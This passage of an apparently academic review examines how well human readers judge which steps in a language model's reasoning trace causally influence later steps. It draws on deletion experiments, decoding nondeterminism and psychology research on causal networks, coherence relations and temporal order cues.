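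A second difficulty is that a model that always writes its most probable token is sensitive to near-ties, so its output can change greatly even when the input text stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a small relative of DeepSeek-R1 in this mode on mathematics problems, changing only the computing configuration. The model's output diverged on more than 90 per cent of the problems at a common 16-bit numerical precision, but on only 2.2 per cent at 32-bit precision. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and found that between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and the task. Whether a token changed depended mainly on how close the two leading candidates were.

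Levy and colleagues used the same hardware for every run, so rounding differences between machines didn't create their results. But deleting a sentence shifts the model's internal numbers, whatever the sentence means. If each deletion independently had a one-in-ten chance of tipping a near-tie, then testing ten earlier sentences would produce at least one change in the target about 65 per cent of the time. The test would record any sentence whose deletion had this effect as crucial, though readers could identify it only by luck.

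Every question includes three deletions that left the target unchanged, so the targets were not sensitive to every edit. This is only a partial safeguard because the researchers built questions from the cases that fitted this pattern. Sampling the next sentence many times with and without each step, or replacing the step with a paraphrase, would be a better check. If a paraphrase of "Okay, let's see" also removed the doubt about the glasses, the original wording would matter more than its meaning. Macar and colleagues argue more generally that a single sample is not enough to judge causal influence.

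The result is also limited because the arithmetic was easy, and models that can solve a problem almost at once have little need for most steps. In their study of advantage, Du and colleagues found that nearly all traces on difficult competition problems contained a step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer, while traces on GSM8K were less likely to contain one. This finding doesn't carry over directly, because the narrative test concerns the next sentence rather than the answer, but it suggests that harder problems might give readers more influential steps to find.

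Some evidence suggests that stated steps matter more in other tasks. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports an experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on problems that require a chain of several facts. The researchers replaced the model's internal activations at a stated step with ones that should lead to a different answer. The model gave exactly the answer they had predicted in about 77 per cent of cases, compared with 9 to 13 per cent when they made replacements at random positions. The experiment involved no human readers, but a person who followed the stated facts on such problems might name many of the right steps.

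The participants were also new to the task. They received no training and no feedback on their answers, so they had no way to discover that a filler phrase could be correct. Their accuracy stayed steady across 50 questions, which shows that repetition alone did not help. It does not show how well they would do after seeing worked examples.

### Conclusions that survive

These problems make the answer key less reliable, but accidental answers alone are unlikely to explain the low scores. Suppose that half of the answers in the key were accidents and that participants guessed a quarter of those correctly. To average 29 per cent overall, they would have been right on only 33 per cent of the remaining questions. Nine answers in ten would have to be accidents for participants to have scored even 65 per cent on the sound questions. Untrained readers could therefore probably seldom predict which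 deletion would change the next sentence in these traces. Agreement among them was also a poor sign that they were right.

The test gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title that people perceive wrong narratives. A participant who chose the restart as the source of the model's question about lost progress may have been right about the information the model used, but overlooked that the model had another copy of it. Participants were also answering a question about a hypothetical deletion and could not answer "none of these" or "I can't tell", so their choices may not match the story they would have told if asked simply how the model reached its answer.

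Levy and colleagues go further and call reasoning models "a new kind of language-users" that follow very different rules from people. *State over Tokens* cites the test under the heading of a semantic mismatch between model and reader. The scores don't establish such a mismatch. A near-tie could have produced the result on the glasses question even if the model used every word in its ordinary sense, and on the dance-class question the model reacted to a missing derivation much as a person might. The test also had no comparison with human writing. Nobody can return a person to the same state of mind and delete one remark, so it's unclear how well readers would predict the effect of such a deletion on another person.

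### Other evidence about readers

No direct replication or detailed published reply seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) is the nearest study of human readers. Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 participants solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic, and the solutions averaged about four steps. Participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and a step that introduced important support. They could also answer "none" or "not sure".

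Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues agreed only weakly on which steps mattered. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. For plain step-by-step solutions, it was 0.30 for the key step and 0.07 for the supporting step. These figures are compatible with the narrative test, where agreement by half the participants can also correspond to an alpha of about 0.11. Lim and colleagues measured only agreement because they thought correct dependence was too hard to define unambiguously, so we can't tell from their results whether the people who agreed had found the steps GPT-5 relied on.

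The disagreement may partly reflect different ways of reading. Some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* began by judging whether the model's plan was reasonable. Others looked for key assumptions and results, or watched for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Four said they couldn't follow premises to conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched.

Readers did much better at finding planted errors in the study by Lim and colleagues. The researchers put a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. In plain step-by-step solutions, participants picked out the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7 per cent of the correct ones. The solutions were short and the errors deliberately easy to pin down, so longer traces would probably be harder. A reader can check a calculation or a premise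 against the problem, but finding out whether the model relied on it requires running the model again.

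## The causal network readers build from a story

People who read a story work out which events caused which others, and the links they find affect what they remember and what they consider important. Two papers from 1985, one by Trabasso and Sperry and the other by Trabasso and van den Broek, set out the influential causal network model, in which readers build a network of causal links among events as they make sense of a story. These psychologists studied human readers and ordinary stories, but they decided whether two events were linked by asking almost the same question that Levy and colleagues ask when they delete a step from a trace.

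### Necessity, sufficiency and types of link

An analyst links event A to event B if, in the circumstances of the story, B would not have happened without A. *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts* (Fletcher and Bloom, 1988) calls this "necessity in the circumstances". The circumstances matter because few causes are necessary in general. A house can burn down without a falling candle, but in a particular story the fire may not have started without one. *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension* (Cevasco and van den Broek, 2019) lists two further conditions. A cause can't come after its effect, and it must still be in force when the effect occurs. A goal, for example, stays in force while somebody pursues it.

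The everyday idea of a cause also includes sufficiency. One event is sufficient for another if, in the circumstances, the second is likely to follow. Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000), in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, illustrate necessity and sufficiency with a man called Jimmy, who opens a door and walks through it. Opening the door is necessary for walking through it. Walking through it is sufficient for being outside the room. Walking through is also necessary for slamming the door behind him, but not sufficient, because Jimmy could have done many other things instead. A causal relation is strongest when it has both properties.

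The network account distinguishes four types of link:

- A physical link connects an event to a change in the state of a person or object.
- A psychological link connects an event to somebody's inner reaction.
- A motivational link connects a goal to an attempt to achieve it.
- An enabling link connects an event to something that needed it but did not have to follow from it.

The causal chain is the sequence of links from the story's opening to its outcome. An event that has a cause but causes nothing further is a dead end.

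### A network for a six-sentence story

Here is an invented story:

1. A gust of wind knocked a lit candle against a curtain.
2. The curtain caught fire.
3. Ida wanted to put the fire out.
4. She filled a bucket at the pump.
5. She splashed some of the water on her shoes.
6. She put out the fire with the rest.

Without the gust there would have been no fire, and without the fire Ida would never have gone to the pump. Necessity therefore passes along the chain, and event 1 is necessary for event 6. An analyst can keep the network readable by drawing only direct links. In *Predicting Without Modeling*, Frank, Koppen and colleagues (2005) describe a rule for this from a later computer version of the account. The rule omits the link from A to B if A caused an event in between that then caused B, which leaves five links here.

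| Link | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | Physical | The candle set the curtain alight |
| 2 → 3 | Psychological | Ida reacted to the fire |
| 3 → 4 | Motivational | She fetched water to put it out |
| 4 → 5 | Enabling | She could not have splashed water she didn't have |
| 4 → 6 | Enabling | She needed the water to put out the fire |

The chain consists of events 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and event 5 is a dead end. Event 4 has three links, events 2 and 3 have two each, and the others have one. Readers should recall an event more easily and consider it more important if it has more links, and also if it is on the chain. The account therefore predicts that readers will remember the bucket (event 4) best and rate it most important, and that they will be most likely to forget the wet shoes (event 5). Events 1 and 6 have no more links than the shoes, but they should do better because they are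 on the chain.

The ranking depends partly on the analyst. Ida's goal lasts until the fire is out, so an analyst might reasonably add a direct motivational link from 3 to 6. Wanting to put out the fire would then tie with filling the bucket.

### Recall and importance

Both 1985 papers supported these predictions. Trabasso and van den Broek found that people recalled an event better if it had more causal links and if it was on the causal chain. In both papers, college students also rated well-connected events as more important.

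Fletcher and Bloom repeated the recall analysis in finer detail. They gave 48 psychology students simple ten-sentence stories and asked them to write down as much as they could remember. There were eight stories, and each student recalled four. In one, a farmer wants a stubborn donkey in the barn and hopes his dog's barking will frighten it inside. The lazy dog won't bark, the cat won't scratch the dog, and the farmer drops a stone on the cat's tail. Fletcher and Bloom divided the stories into propositions, units of meaning smaller than a sentence, and calculated how often students recalled each one.

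The number of causal links a proposition had explained 22 per cent of the variance in recall between propositions, and whether it was on the causal chain explained 24 per cent. These two measures overlap heavily. Together with the number of links through shared people and objects, they explained 27 per cent, but links through shared people and objects contributed almost nothing to that figure.

A reader can't hold a whole story in mind while looking for causes, so Fletcher and Bloom also tested several ideas about what people keep in short-term memory. The best was that readers keep the latest event that has a cause but no consequence yet. They predicted recall from three variables: how long a proposition would stay in memory under this rule, how many causal links a reader could notice while it was there, and how many links through shared people or objects. Together these explained 31 per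 cent of the variance in recall. When the researchers chose the contents of memory at random, the variables explained 18 per cent, all of it due to links within single sentences.

By this rule, a reader would detect only 61 per cent of the causal links in the eight stories without searching further back. In Ida's story, a reader could miss the link between the bucket and the fire. After the fifth sentence, the reader has the wet shoes in short-term memory and must retrieve the bucket from longer-term memory to understand how she put out the fire.

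These studies mostly show a correlation, and an event with many causal links may be memorable for other reasons. Two experiments that altered the stories make that explanation less likely. Cevasco and van den Broek report that Omanson (1982) found students recalled the same events more often when the events were part of the causal chain than when they were dead ends. In *Causal networks versus goal hierarchies in summarizing text*, van den Broek and Trabasso (1986) changed whether a character's goal was the main one or served a larger one. Cevasco and Buralli (2023) report in *Construction of coherence in the comprehension of narratives* that demoting a goal made readers less likely to mention it in a summary only if the goal also lost causal links.

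The highest figures come from O'Brien and Myers's (1987) study of how quickly people retrieve information, *The role of causal connections in the retrieval of text*. Students read 16 passages, such as one about a woman who buys a doll early in the story and a pie near the end while Christmas shopping, then answered questions about both items aloud. On average they took about 1.9 seconds, whether the item came early or late. The differences within individual passages followed the causal network, especially the number of links between the item and the story's first event. Five measures taken from the network explained 80 per cent of the variance in these differences, and a second experiment with 40 new students gave the same result.

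The 80 per cent figure is too high, because with only 16 passages, five measures unrelated to retrieval time would explain about a third of the variance by chance. A standard correction lowers it to about 70 per cent, which is still a close fit. Six other measures, including word length and reading time, did no better than chance.

Causal connections also predict how well people recall films, but less strongly. In *Predicting memory from the network structure of naturalistic events*, Lee and Chen (2022) showed 15 people ten short films in a brain scanner and had them retell the plots. Independent coders marked which events were causally related. The correlation between an event's causal connections and the share of people who recalled it was 0.29, or about 8 per cent of the variance. The effect held after Lee and Chen controlled for similarity of meaning between events, and it appeared again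 in an online experiment with 393 people and ten new films. It therefore seems to extend beyond stories written for experiments, but to be smaller there. Fletcher and Bloom's stories each contained four goals nested or arranged by design, which probably made the causal structure unusually prominent.

### Links between distant sentences

An older theory held that readers build a chain in which each event has at most one cause and one consequence. In a network, an event can have several of each, and they can be far apart in the text. Van den Broek and Lorch (1993), in *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, tested the two ideas by priming, which measures whether seeing one item speeds up the response to another. In three experiments, people read brief stories and then tried to recognise events from them as fast as they could. Just before each event, they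 saw another sentence from or about the story.

People recognised an event faster after a sentence about one of its causes or consequences than after one about an unrelated event or a general reminder of the story. This happened whether the two events were next to each other in the text or separated by other sentences. If memory linked only neighbouring events, the effect would not appear for separated ones.

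Readers' explicit judgments have a similar structure. In a 1989 study, Trabasso, van den Broek and Suh asked people to rate how strongly pairs of clauses from four stories were related. The ratings fell steadily as the number of causal links separating two clauses grew, regardless of how far apart the clauses were in time. In Ida's story, then, readers should see the gust of wind as a cause of her trip to the pump, but a weaker one than her wish to put out the fire. Participants rated physical links highest, followed by motivational, psychological and enabling links. When they were asked about causing instead of necessity, they rated enabling links clearly lower than the rest. People seem to want a cause to make its effect likely, not just to be necessary for it.

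### Events and sentences

The test for a causal link in a story and the removal test for a reasoning trace have nearly the same wording, but the researcher takes away an event in the first and a reasoning step in the second. Frank and colleagues ask whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one, "all other things being equal". Levy and colleagues define causal dependence by removing a step, "all else being equal".

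| | Story test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | An event | A sentence |
| What might change | Whether a later event happens | What the model writes next |
| How to find out | Imagine the story without the event | Run the model without the sentence |

Suppose an editor deletes the sentence "She filled a bucket at the pump". Ida still puts out the fire with water, and a reader will assume that she got it from somewhere, so the deletion leaves the event in the story. If Ida had not filled the bucket, the curtain would have kept burning. A story reader asks what would have happened without the event, whereas the removal test deletes the sentence and has a language model continue the text.

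The two tests also treat consequences differently. A reader who imagines the story without the candle falling also removes the fire, the wish to put it out and the bucket. The removal test deletes one sentence but keeps everything the model wrote afterwards, including sentences it might not have written without the deleted one. Resampling is closer to the story test in this respect, because the model can write a different continuation. But it still concerns sentences, and its results depend on the model rather than on how fires and buckets behave.

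The strict test can also differ from readers' judgments when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose a neighbour had emptied a second bucket over the curtain at the same moment, and either bucket would have put out the fire. Neither was necessary, so the strict test finds no link, but most people would still say that the water put out the fire. Similarly, when a trace restates a fact, either statement may be enough to support a later step. A reader may then name the restatement as a source, although the removal test finds no dependence on it.

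How a text presents events also affects readers' thoughts about what might have been different. Trabasso and Bartolone, in a 2003 study that Frank and colleagues re-examined, used a story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car accident after taking an unusual route home or leaving work at an unusual time. Participants ranked several "If only" thoughts by how likely his family and friends were to have them, with 1 as the most likely. The thought that he should have gone another way had an average rank of 1.59 when the story gave a reason for the unusual route and 2.04 when it didn't. For the unusual departure time, the ranks were 1.88 with a reason and 2.61 without. The accident was the same in each case, and only the explanation changed. If readers treat reasoning traces similarly, they may think first of a step explained at length as the one that mattered, regardless of how the model used it.

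### The story test applied to a trace

Readers can treat the opening of the sprint trace as a short story about an imagined solver who reads the problem, sets a goal, makes a plan and carries it out. The links in this story concern what the solver would have done, and an analyst can draw them without running a model.

The solver sets out to find the weekly total (step 3) because the question asks for it. That goal motivates the decision to break the problem down (step 4), which motivates the decision to understand its components first (step 5). The solver then lists two components, the number of sprints (step 6) and their length (step 7). Reading the numbers in the problem (step 2) enables both steps. The rule for direct links therefore gives six links: 3 → 4, 4 → 5, 5 → 6, 5 → 7, 2 → 6 and 2 → 7.

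| Step | Event in the solver's story | Story links | Effect on step 7 when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begins with "Okay, let's see" | 0 | None |
| 2 | Reads the numbers | 2 | None |
| 3 | Sets the goal | 1 | Not reported |
| 4 | Decides to break the problem down | 2 | Changes it |
| 5 | Decides to understand the components | 3 | None |
| 6 | Lists the number of sprints | 2 | Too close to test |
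| 7 | Lists the length of each sprint | 2 | Target |

The story test ranks step 5 as the most important and identifies steps 2 and 5 as the direct causes of step 7. Deleting either of them had no effect on step 7, but deleting step 4, which is one link further back, did. The test is right about the opening remark, which has no links and had no effect when deleted.

In step 2, a sound judgment about the story can lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. A solver who had never read the numbers could not have listed the length of a sprint, but the model has still read them even if the sentence is deleted.

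A reader who builds this network won't necessarily pick the wrong step. An analyst who treats the goal and the plan as still active would link steps 3 and 4 directly to everything that follows them, and steps 3, 4 and 5 would then tie with four links each. Step 4 would be one of several good candidates, with nothing in the solver's story to distinguish it from the others.

### How far the account reaches

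Analysts rather than readers draw most of these networks. They usually agree, but agreement can be high partly because one label fits most of the items they judge. In the study by van den Broek and colleagues, 30 students wrote continuations at 16 points in a story, and two judges decided whether each one was causally related to the sentence before it. The judges agreed 91 per cent of the time. But 86 per cent of the continuations counted as causal, and two judges applying that label at random to 86 per cent of them would have agreed about 76 per cent of the time. Some studies use fewer judges. In *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory*, a single rater judged the causal links for each version of one of the two stories.

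The computer version still relied on human judgment. Analysts entered the causal links by hand, and the program adjusted their strength as it processed the story. Frank and colleagues found that the program's output explained 82 per cent of the variance in the answers to an earlier "If only" experiment, and that the analysts' original links explained 81 per cent on their own. The predictions worked because the analysts had already understood the story. A network that an analyst draws for a reasoning trace would likewise record the dependencies that the trace describes.

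The kind of text matters too. Cevasco and Buralli note that researchers wrote most of the materials themselves and seldom used spontaneous speech. In *The mental representation of narrative*, Waddill found causal priming for anecdotes about everyday events but none for folk tales, which readers seemed to organise around a theme instead. None of these experiments used a reasoning trace, which has a solver's goals and attempts like a story but also premises and calculations like a textbook. Cevasco and van den Broek describe some evidence from textbooks. Students recalled explanatory texts better, and answered more questions about them, after researchers added sentences that increased the number of causal connections.

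Writers may give story readers good reason to look for causes. In the continuation experiment, van den Broek and colleagues asked only what happened next, yet 414 of the 480 continuations were causally related to the sentence before. Of the 409 that described a consequence, all but seven described something that required the previous event. A reader who assumes that an event in a story required the one before it will therefore often be right.

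## Why readers take neighbouring sentences as cause and effect

The causal network model describes links across a whole story. Readers build that network one sentence at a time, and they have to work out how each new one relates to the text before it. When writers leave the relation unstated, as they often do, readers often supply a cause.

### Coherence relations

Compare two short texts:

- Max fell. John pushed him.
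- Max fell. John helped him up.

Both texts report a fall and then something John did, with no connective between the two. Most people understand that the push came before the fall and caused it, while the help came afterwards. Since the order of the sentences is the same in both texts, the difference in interpretation must come from the reader's knowledge that pushes make people fall and that people help those who have fallen. Linguists call the link a reader infers between two pieces of text a coherence relation.

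For other relations, the order of the sentences does matter. *From implicit to explicit* (Blochowiak, Grisot and Degand, 2022) illustrates this with "Tom took off his shoes. He went to bed." Reversing the sentences changes the order of events, because only the sentence order shows which came first. Another of its examples, "Tom was tired. He went to bed", means much the same in either order, since readers already know that tiredness makes people go to bed.

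The linguist Andrew Kehler, following the philosopher David Hume, sorts coherence relations into three families: resemblance, contiguity, and cause and effect. Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides use a formal logic to model how readers choose among relations, with rules that hold unless something overrides them. One rule is that events happened in the order the text reports them. A more specific rule is that if somebody pushed Max and Max fell, the push probably caused the fall. When two rules conflict, the more specific one applies, so the reader of the first text about Max infers that the push came before the fall.

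Conclusions of this kind are defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel them without contradicting the text. Suppose the first text continues, "Max was already on the ground, and John was rolling him clear of the road." The reader gives up the idea that the push caused the fall, although both original sentences remain true. Further information cannot cancel a valid deduction in this way. If four trays hold six eggs each, the total is 24 whatever else we learn about the farm.

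A single grammatical word can weaken a causal inference. Rohde, Tyler and Carlson (2017), in *Form and function*, tested sentences such as one in which a professor notes that a student teacher did not look confident "and the students were poorly behaved". In two studies, readers were less likely to infer that the teacher's lack of confidence affected the students when the second part began "and that the students". The extra "that" adds no information about the teacher or the students, but it makes the two observations look more like separate items on a list.

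Readers will also assume facts that a text doesn't state in order to connect its sentences. *Searching for signals* (Marchal, 2025) gives the example "Mary is cycling to work. She loves pizza." A reader might suppose that Mary has eaten a lot of pizza lately and is cycling to burn it off. Rohde, Levy and Kehler (2011) recount Jerry Hobbs's 1979 argument that readers' willingness to make such assumptions shows how actively they look for coherence.

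The relation a reader infers between sentences depends on what the reader knows. Marchal asked experts in biomedicine and economics to insert connectives into texts from both fields. The biomedical experts inferred the relations in biomedical papers more accurately than the economics experts did, but the two groups did equally well on financial news, which is written for a wider audience. Someone reading a reasoning trace will mostly draw on knowledge of how people solve problems, which may not apply to the model.

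### Causality by default and continuity

In 2005 the linguist Ted Sanders proposed the causality-by-default hypothesis, which holds that readers look for the most informative relation between sentences. A causal relation is more informative than the others because it includes them. If Tom went to bed because he was tired, then he was tired, he went to bed, and the tiredness came first or at least overlapped. Readers therefore start by assuming that two consecutive sentences describe a cause and its effect, and accept a less informative relation only when a causal one doesn't fit.

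Under the rival continuity hypothesis (Segal and colleagues, 1991; Murray, 1997), readers expect the next sentence to stay in the same situation and move forward in time. An effect that follows its cause meets this expectation, but a further detail about the same event can too. A contrast or a jump back in time breaks the continuity and slows reading, unless a word such as "but" has prepared the reader.

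| | Causality by default | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Without a connective | People read causal pairs fastest | People read continuous pairs fastest, whether or not they are causal |
| With a connective | It helps least when the relation is causal | It helps most when the text changes direction |
| "Because" compared with "so" | No prediction | "Because" has the larger effect, since it goes back from effect to cause |

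*Implicitness of Discourse Relations*, by Torabi Asr and Demberg, reviews Murray's own experiments, which gave some support to each side. When he asked people to continue a text after a full stop, most wrote a cause or consequence of the previous sentence, which favours causality by default. When he put unsuitable connectives between sentences, words such as "but" disrupted reading most, and causal words disrupted it no more than additive ones such as "also". This suggests that readers were reacting to a false signal of a break, and that causality made no difference.

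A 1995 experiment by Millis and colleagues is evidence against a strong tendency to infer causes by default. They took pairs of sentences that could describe a cause and its effect but did not obviously do so, joined them with a full stop, "and", "after" or "because", and then asked participants a "why" question. Participants reliably inferred a cause only when they had read "because". A full stop between two sentences is evidently not enough to make readers infer a cause when the content leaves the matter open.

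### How often unmarked neighbours are causal

Torabi Asr and Demberg tested both hypotheses on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, in which annotators had labelled the relations between clauses and sentences. They reasoned that writers tend to leave out words that readers can do without. Writers should therefore often omit "so" and "because" if readers expect causes, and omit "then" more often than "after" if readers expect time to move forward.

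| Relation | With a connective | Without | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, then effect | 752 | 1,704 | 69% |
| Effect, then cause | 1,488 | 2,467 | 62% |
| Earlier event, then later one | 986 | 536 | 35% |
| Later event, then earlier one | 1,101 | 161 | 13% |
| Concession ("although", "but") | 1,196 | 217 | 15% |
| All relations | 19,009 | 16,327 | 46% |

The results fit both hypotheses. Writers left causal relations unmarked more often than average, and they marked backward relations more often than forward ones. But they left restatements unmarked even more often than causes, so readers can apparently infer relations other than causal ones without help too.

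Of the 16,327 unmarked relations in the same counts, 4,171 were causal. Cause was the most common type, but a reader who assumed it at every unmarked join in these articles would be wrong about three times in four. The story continuations that van den Broek and colleagues collected, however, were mostly causal, so a habit that works well for stories could work badly for other kinds of text. Traces contain many restatements, plans and checks, so they may be more like the newspaper articles than like stories.

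The corpus evidence has two weaknesses. Annotators labelled each unmarked relation by inserting the connective that seemed to fit, so if readers are biased towards causes, the labels will share that bias. The assumption that writers omit connectives when readers already expect the relation also failed a test in the same study. Verbs such as "scold" and "humiliate" lead readers to expect a reason, so writers should have left out "because" more often after them. But writers left reasons unmarked in 61 per cent of cases after these verbs and 65 per cent after other verbs.

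### Reading times

Reading experiments measure readers' expectations more directly. In one of Marchal's experiments, a connective sped up the reading of concessions but not of results. The causality-by-default hypothesis predicts this pattern, but so does the continuity hypothesis, because a concession changes the direction of the text. In another experiment in the same dissertation, connectives did speed up the reading of results.

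Comparing causes with plain sequences of events is more informative, and Blochowiak and colleagues did this in French. They analysed data from 46 students, who pressed a key to reveal each sentence in pieces. In one causal item, Philippe forgot to refuel and his car stopped in the middle of the road. In a temporal item, Sarah put on her trainers and went out for a run. The two clauses either had no connective between them or were joined by "et" (and) or a more specific word, "donc" (so) or "puis" (then). The table gives average reading times in milliseconds for the first two pieces of the second clause.

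| | Causal pairs | Temporal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First piece, no connective | 846 | 788 |
| First piece, with a connective | 783–795 | 750–769 |
| Second piece, no connective | 811 | 827 |
| Second piece, with a connective | 753–783 | 796–815 |

Students did not read causal pairs reliably faster than temporal ones on either piece. Connectives also made more difference in the causal pairs, whereas they should make less difference there if readers assume causality by default. The estimates are imprecise, though, and on the second piece they are consistent with students reading causal pairs up to about 90 milliseconds faster. The causal and temporal pairs also used different sentences, so the wording may have hidden a small effect.

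An earlier study by Sanders and Noordman (2000) did find an advantage for causal links in explanatory texts. Participants read a sentence faster when it described the solution to a problem, such as measures to protect the threatened spoonbill, than when it was one item in a list of facts. Blochowiak and colleagues point out that a problem and its solution also hold a text together much more tightly than a list does. This tighter structure, rather than the causal link, may explain the faster reading.

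In *The role of causality in discourse processing* (2013), Mak and Sanders tracked people's eye movements in two experiments. Expecting a cause made causally related sentences easier to process, even if the connective was "when", which is not explicitly causal. The second experiment showed that the expectation helped only if the content of the second clause allowed a causal interpretation. Readers seem to benefit from the expectation after they discover that a causal link fits.

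These expectations also depend on what the text has already explained. In *Expectations from relative clauses*, Hoek, Rohde and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 75 people as they read sentences. In one, Diane fired a man from the London office, and a short clause said either that he had been there last month or that he was embezzling money. The sentence continued with "because" or "and so", followed by "astoundingly". The researchers measured the time from when readers reached "astoundingly" to when they moved past it, including any rereading of earlier text.

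When the description was neutral, readers took 371 milliseconds after "because" and 480 after "and so", which suggests that they were waiting for a reason. When the man was an embezzler, the times were 386 and 450, so the gap shrank from 109 milliseconds to 64. Readers took "who was embezzling money" as the reason for firing him, although grammatically it only identifies him, and so they had less need for another reason. Readers can also form such expectations before reaching a connective. In *Anticipatory looks reveal expectations about discourse relations* (2014), verbs like "scold" led people to look towards a part of the screen they had learned to associate with explanations.

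These studies support the view that readers prefer a causal link when the content allows one, but not that they automatically infer one between every pair of adjacent sentences. The content of a reasoning trace nearly always allows one, because the steps concern the same problem and almost any of them could plausibly have prompted the next. In ordinary text, readers can reject a causal link when the facts don't fit, as with the man who was already on the ground. A trace seldom gives them such a fact, because it doesn't show the computation that would settle the question.

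### Causal closeness in sentence pairs

Some experiments have varied how closely two sentences are related instead of comparing types of relation. Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) had people read a sentence saying that a boy, Joey, was covered in bruises the next day. Depending on the version, the sentence before it said that Joey's brother had punched him repeatedly, that he had fallen off his bicycle, that his mother had become furious with him, or that he had gone to a neighbour's house to play. People took longer to read the sentence about the bruises as the earlier event became a less likely cause, although the wording of that sentence never changed.

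Recall followed a different pattern. Both Keenan and colleagues and Myers, Shinjo and Duffy (1987) found that people remembered moderately related pairs better than very closely or very distantly related ones. The usual explanation is that working out a missing link strengthens the memory. Readers can connect a punch to the bruises with almost no effort, and can barely connect a visit to a neighbour to them at all. To connect a mother's fury to the bruises, they have to imagine a beating. If the same holds for traces, overseers may best remember the links they partly made up.

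How closely two sentences are causally related affects how people read them, even after accounting for how similar the sentences are in meaning. Nahatame tracked the eye movements of Japanese learners of English as they read two-sentence texts. Causal relatedness had a robust effect on how long they looked at the words and how often they looked back. The effect of similarity in meaning depended on how causally related the sentences were and on the learner's reading skill. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and readers don't need native fluency to show it.

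### Connectives as instructions

Many linguists treat connectives as instructions to the reader. On this account, "because" is an instruction to look in the next clause for a cause or reason for the previous one, and it adds no new event to the text.

A causal relation may concern events in the world or somebody's reasoning about them. In "Philippe's car stopped because the tank was empty", the empty tank stopped the car. In "Philippe must be out, because his car is gone", the missing car is the speaker's reason for believing that he left. English uses "because" for both, but Dutch has two common words, "want" and "omdat". *Causal connectives in discourse processing* (2013) reports eye-tracking experiments that compared them. "Want" led readers to take the first clause as somebody's view or judgment, while "omdat" led them to look for an objective cause. When the text did not allow an objective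 cause, readers had serious difficulty with "omdat" by the end of the sentence.

"So" has the same two uses in English. "The tank was empty, so the car stopped" reports a result, and "His car is gone, so he must be out" reports a conclusion. When a trace contains "So 21 eggs are left", the word marks a conclusion, and a reader will look back for the reasons behind it. The reader can then easily treat three claims as one: that the number follows from the earlier steps, that a reasoner drew it from them, and that the model would have written something else without them. A reader can check only the first claim against the text.

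"Therefore" is more formal than "so" and usually marks a conclusion, which gives readers a stronger reason to look for premises. "So" is used more loosely and sometimes doesn't mark a result. In "So first, maybe I should find", from the sprint example, it only opens a new stage of the work, much as it does in conversation.

The interjection "wait" probably prepares readers for a break, as "but" does. In human writing it suggests that the writer has just noticed a problem, so readers expect a correction and search the preceding lines for the mistake. This would explain why most participants in the narrative test wrongly traced "Wait, is that right?" to a price calculation in the glasses problem.

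### Order as a cue to cause

Readers also use the order of the steps as a cue. Effects can't come before their causes, so order is often a good guide, but people rely on it even after being warned that it may mislead them. In *Time as a guide to cause* (2006), Lagnado and Sloman showed participants a virus appearing on the computers in a small network and asked which computers were connected. They explained that the virus could take varying amounts of time to appear, so a computer that showed it later might have caught it earlier. Most participants still preferred connections that matched the order of appearance. Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues note in *Time in Causal Structure Learning* that this preference held even when the pattern of which computers were infected together pointed to different connections.

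In that experiment, the events themselves had a misleading order. White (2006) found a similar error with the order of statements, which is closer to reading a trace. Participants read about changes in the populations of five species in a nature reserve and had to infer which species ate which. Their mistakes were consistent with treating the order of the statements as the order of the changes, even when White told them not to.

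Other experiments suggest that the tendency is widespread but can be weakened. McCormack, Frosch and colleagues (2015) found that both children and adults relied on the order and timing of events over conflicting statistical evidence. Rottman and Keil found that people relied less on timing when they believed that successive observations were independent, although they still used it somewhat. Telling overseers that the order of a trace proves little might therefore reduce the error without removing it.

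Order does provide some information, and Bramley and colleagues show how much with a simple model. Suppose a device has components A and B and an effect E, and they switch on in the order A, B, E. The researchers considered seven possible causal structures, of which this order rules out only two. Their model then favours structures that could have produced few other orders:

P(structure given the order) ∝ P(structure) × 1/N

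N is the number of orders the structure allows, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A chain, in which A causes B and B causes E, allows only one order. A fork, in which A causes both B and E, allows three, because B can come before E, after it or at the same moment. If the two structures were equally likely beforehand, the chain is now three times as likely as the fork, so it is reasonable for such a device to prefer the chain.

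The argument is weaker for a trace. A model can't write two steps at once, so a fork allows two orders instead of three, and the chain is at most twice as likely as the fork. Even the factor of two assumes that the model was equally likely to write the two dependent steps in either order. In the solver's story behind the sprint trace, the steps giving the number of sprints and their length form a fork, but a reader going by order alone would see a chain.

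Bramley and colleagues found that people watching a device could tell a causal chain from a fork by how much the intervals between events varied, even when the events always occurred in the same order. Readers of a finished trace don't see these intervals.

The order of steps in a trace limits which steps could have affected which, but it does not show which ones did. A step can depend only on the question and on earlier steps, so the twentieth step could depend on any of 19 others. A trace of 20 steps contains 190 pairs in which one step could have affected another, and only 19 of those pairs are neighbours. Popa (2020), in *A Psychological Approach to Causal Understanding and the Temporal Asymmetry*, points out that seeing one event follow another leads people to suspect a cause, but the two may be unrelated or may both result from something else. In a trace, that common source is often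 the question.

Choosing a nearby step is better than choosing at random by some measures, since attention-masking scores also tend to link steps that are close together. But the step immediately before the target was never an option in the narrative test, so a habit of linking direct neighbours can explain participants' errors there only if it also leads them to choose steps further back.

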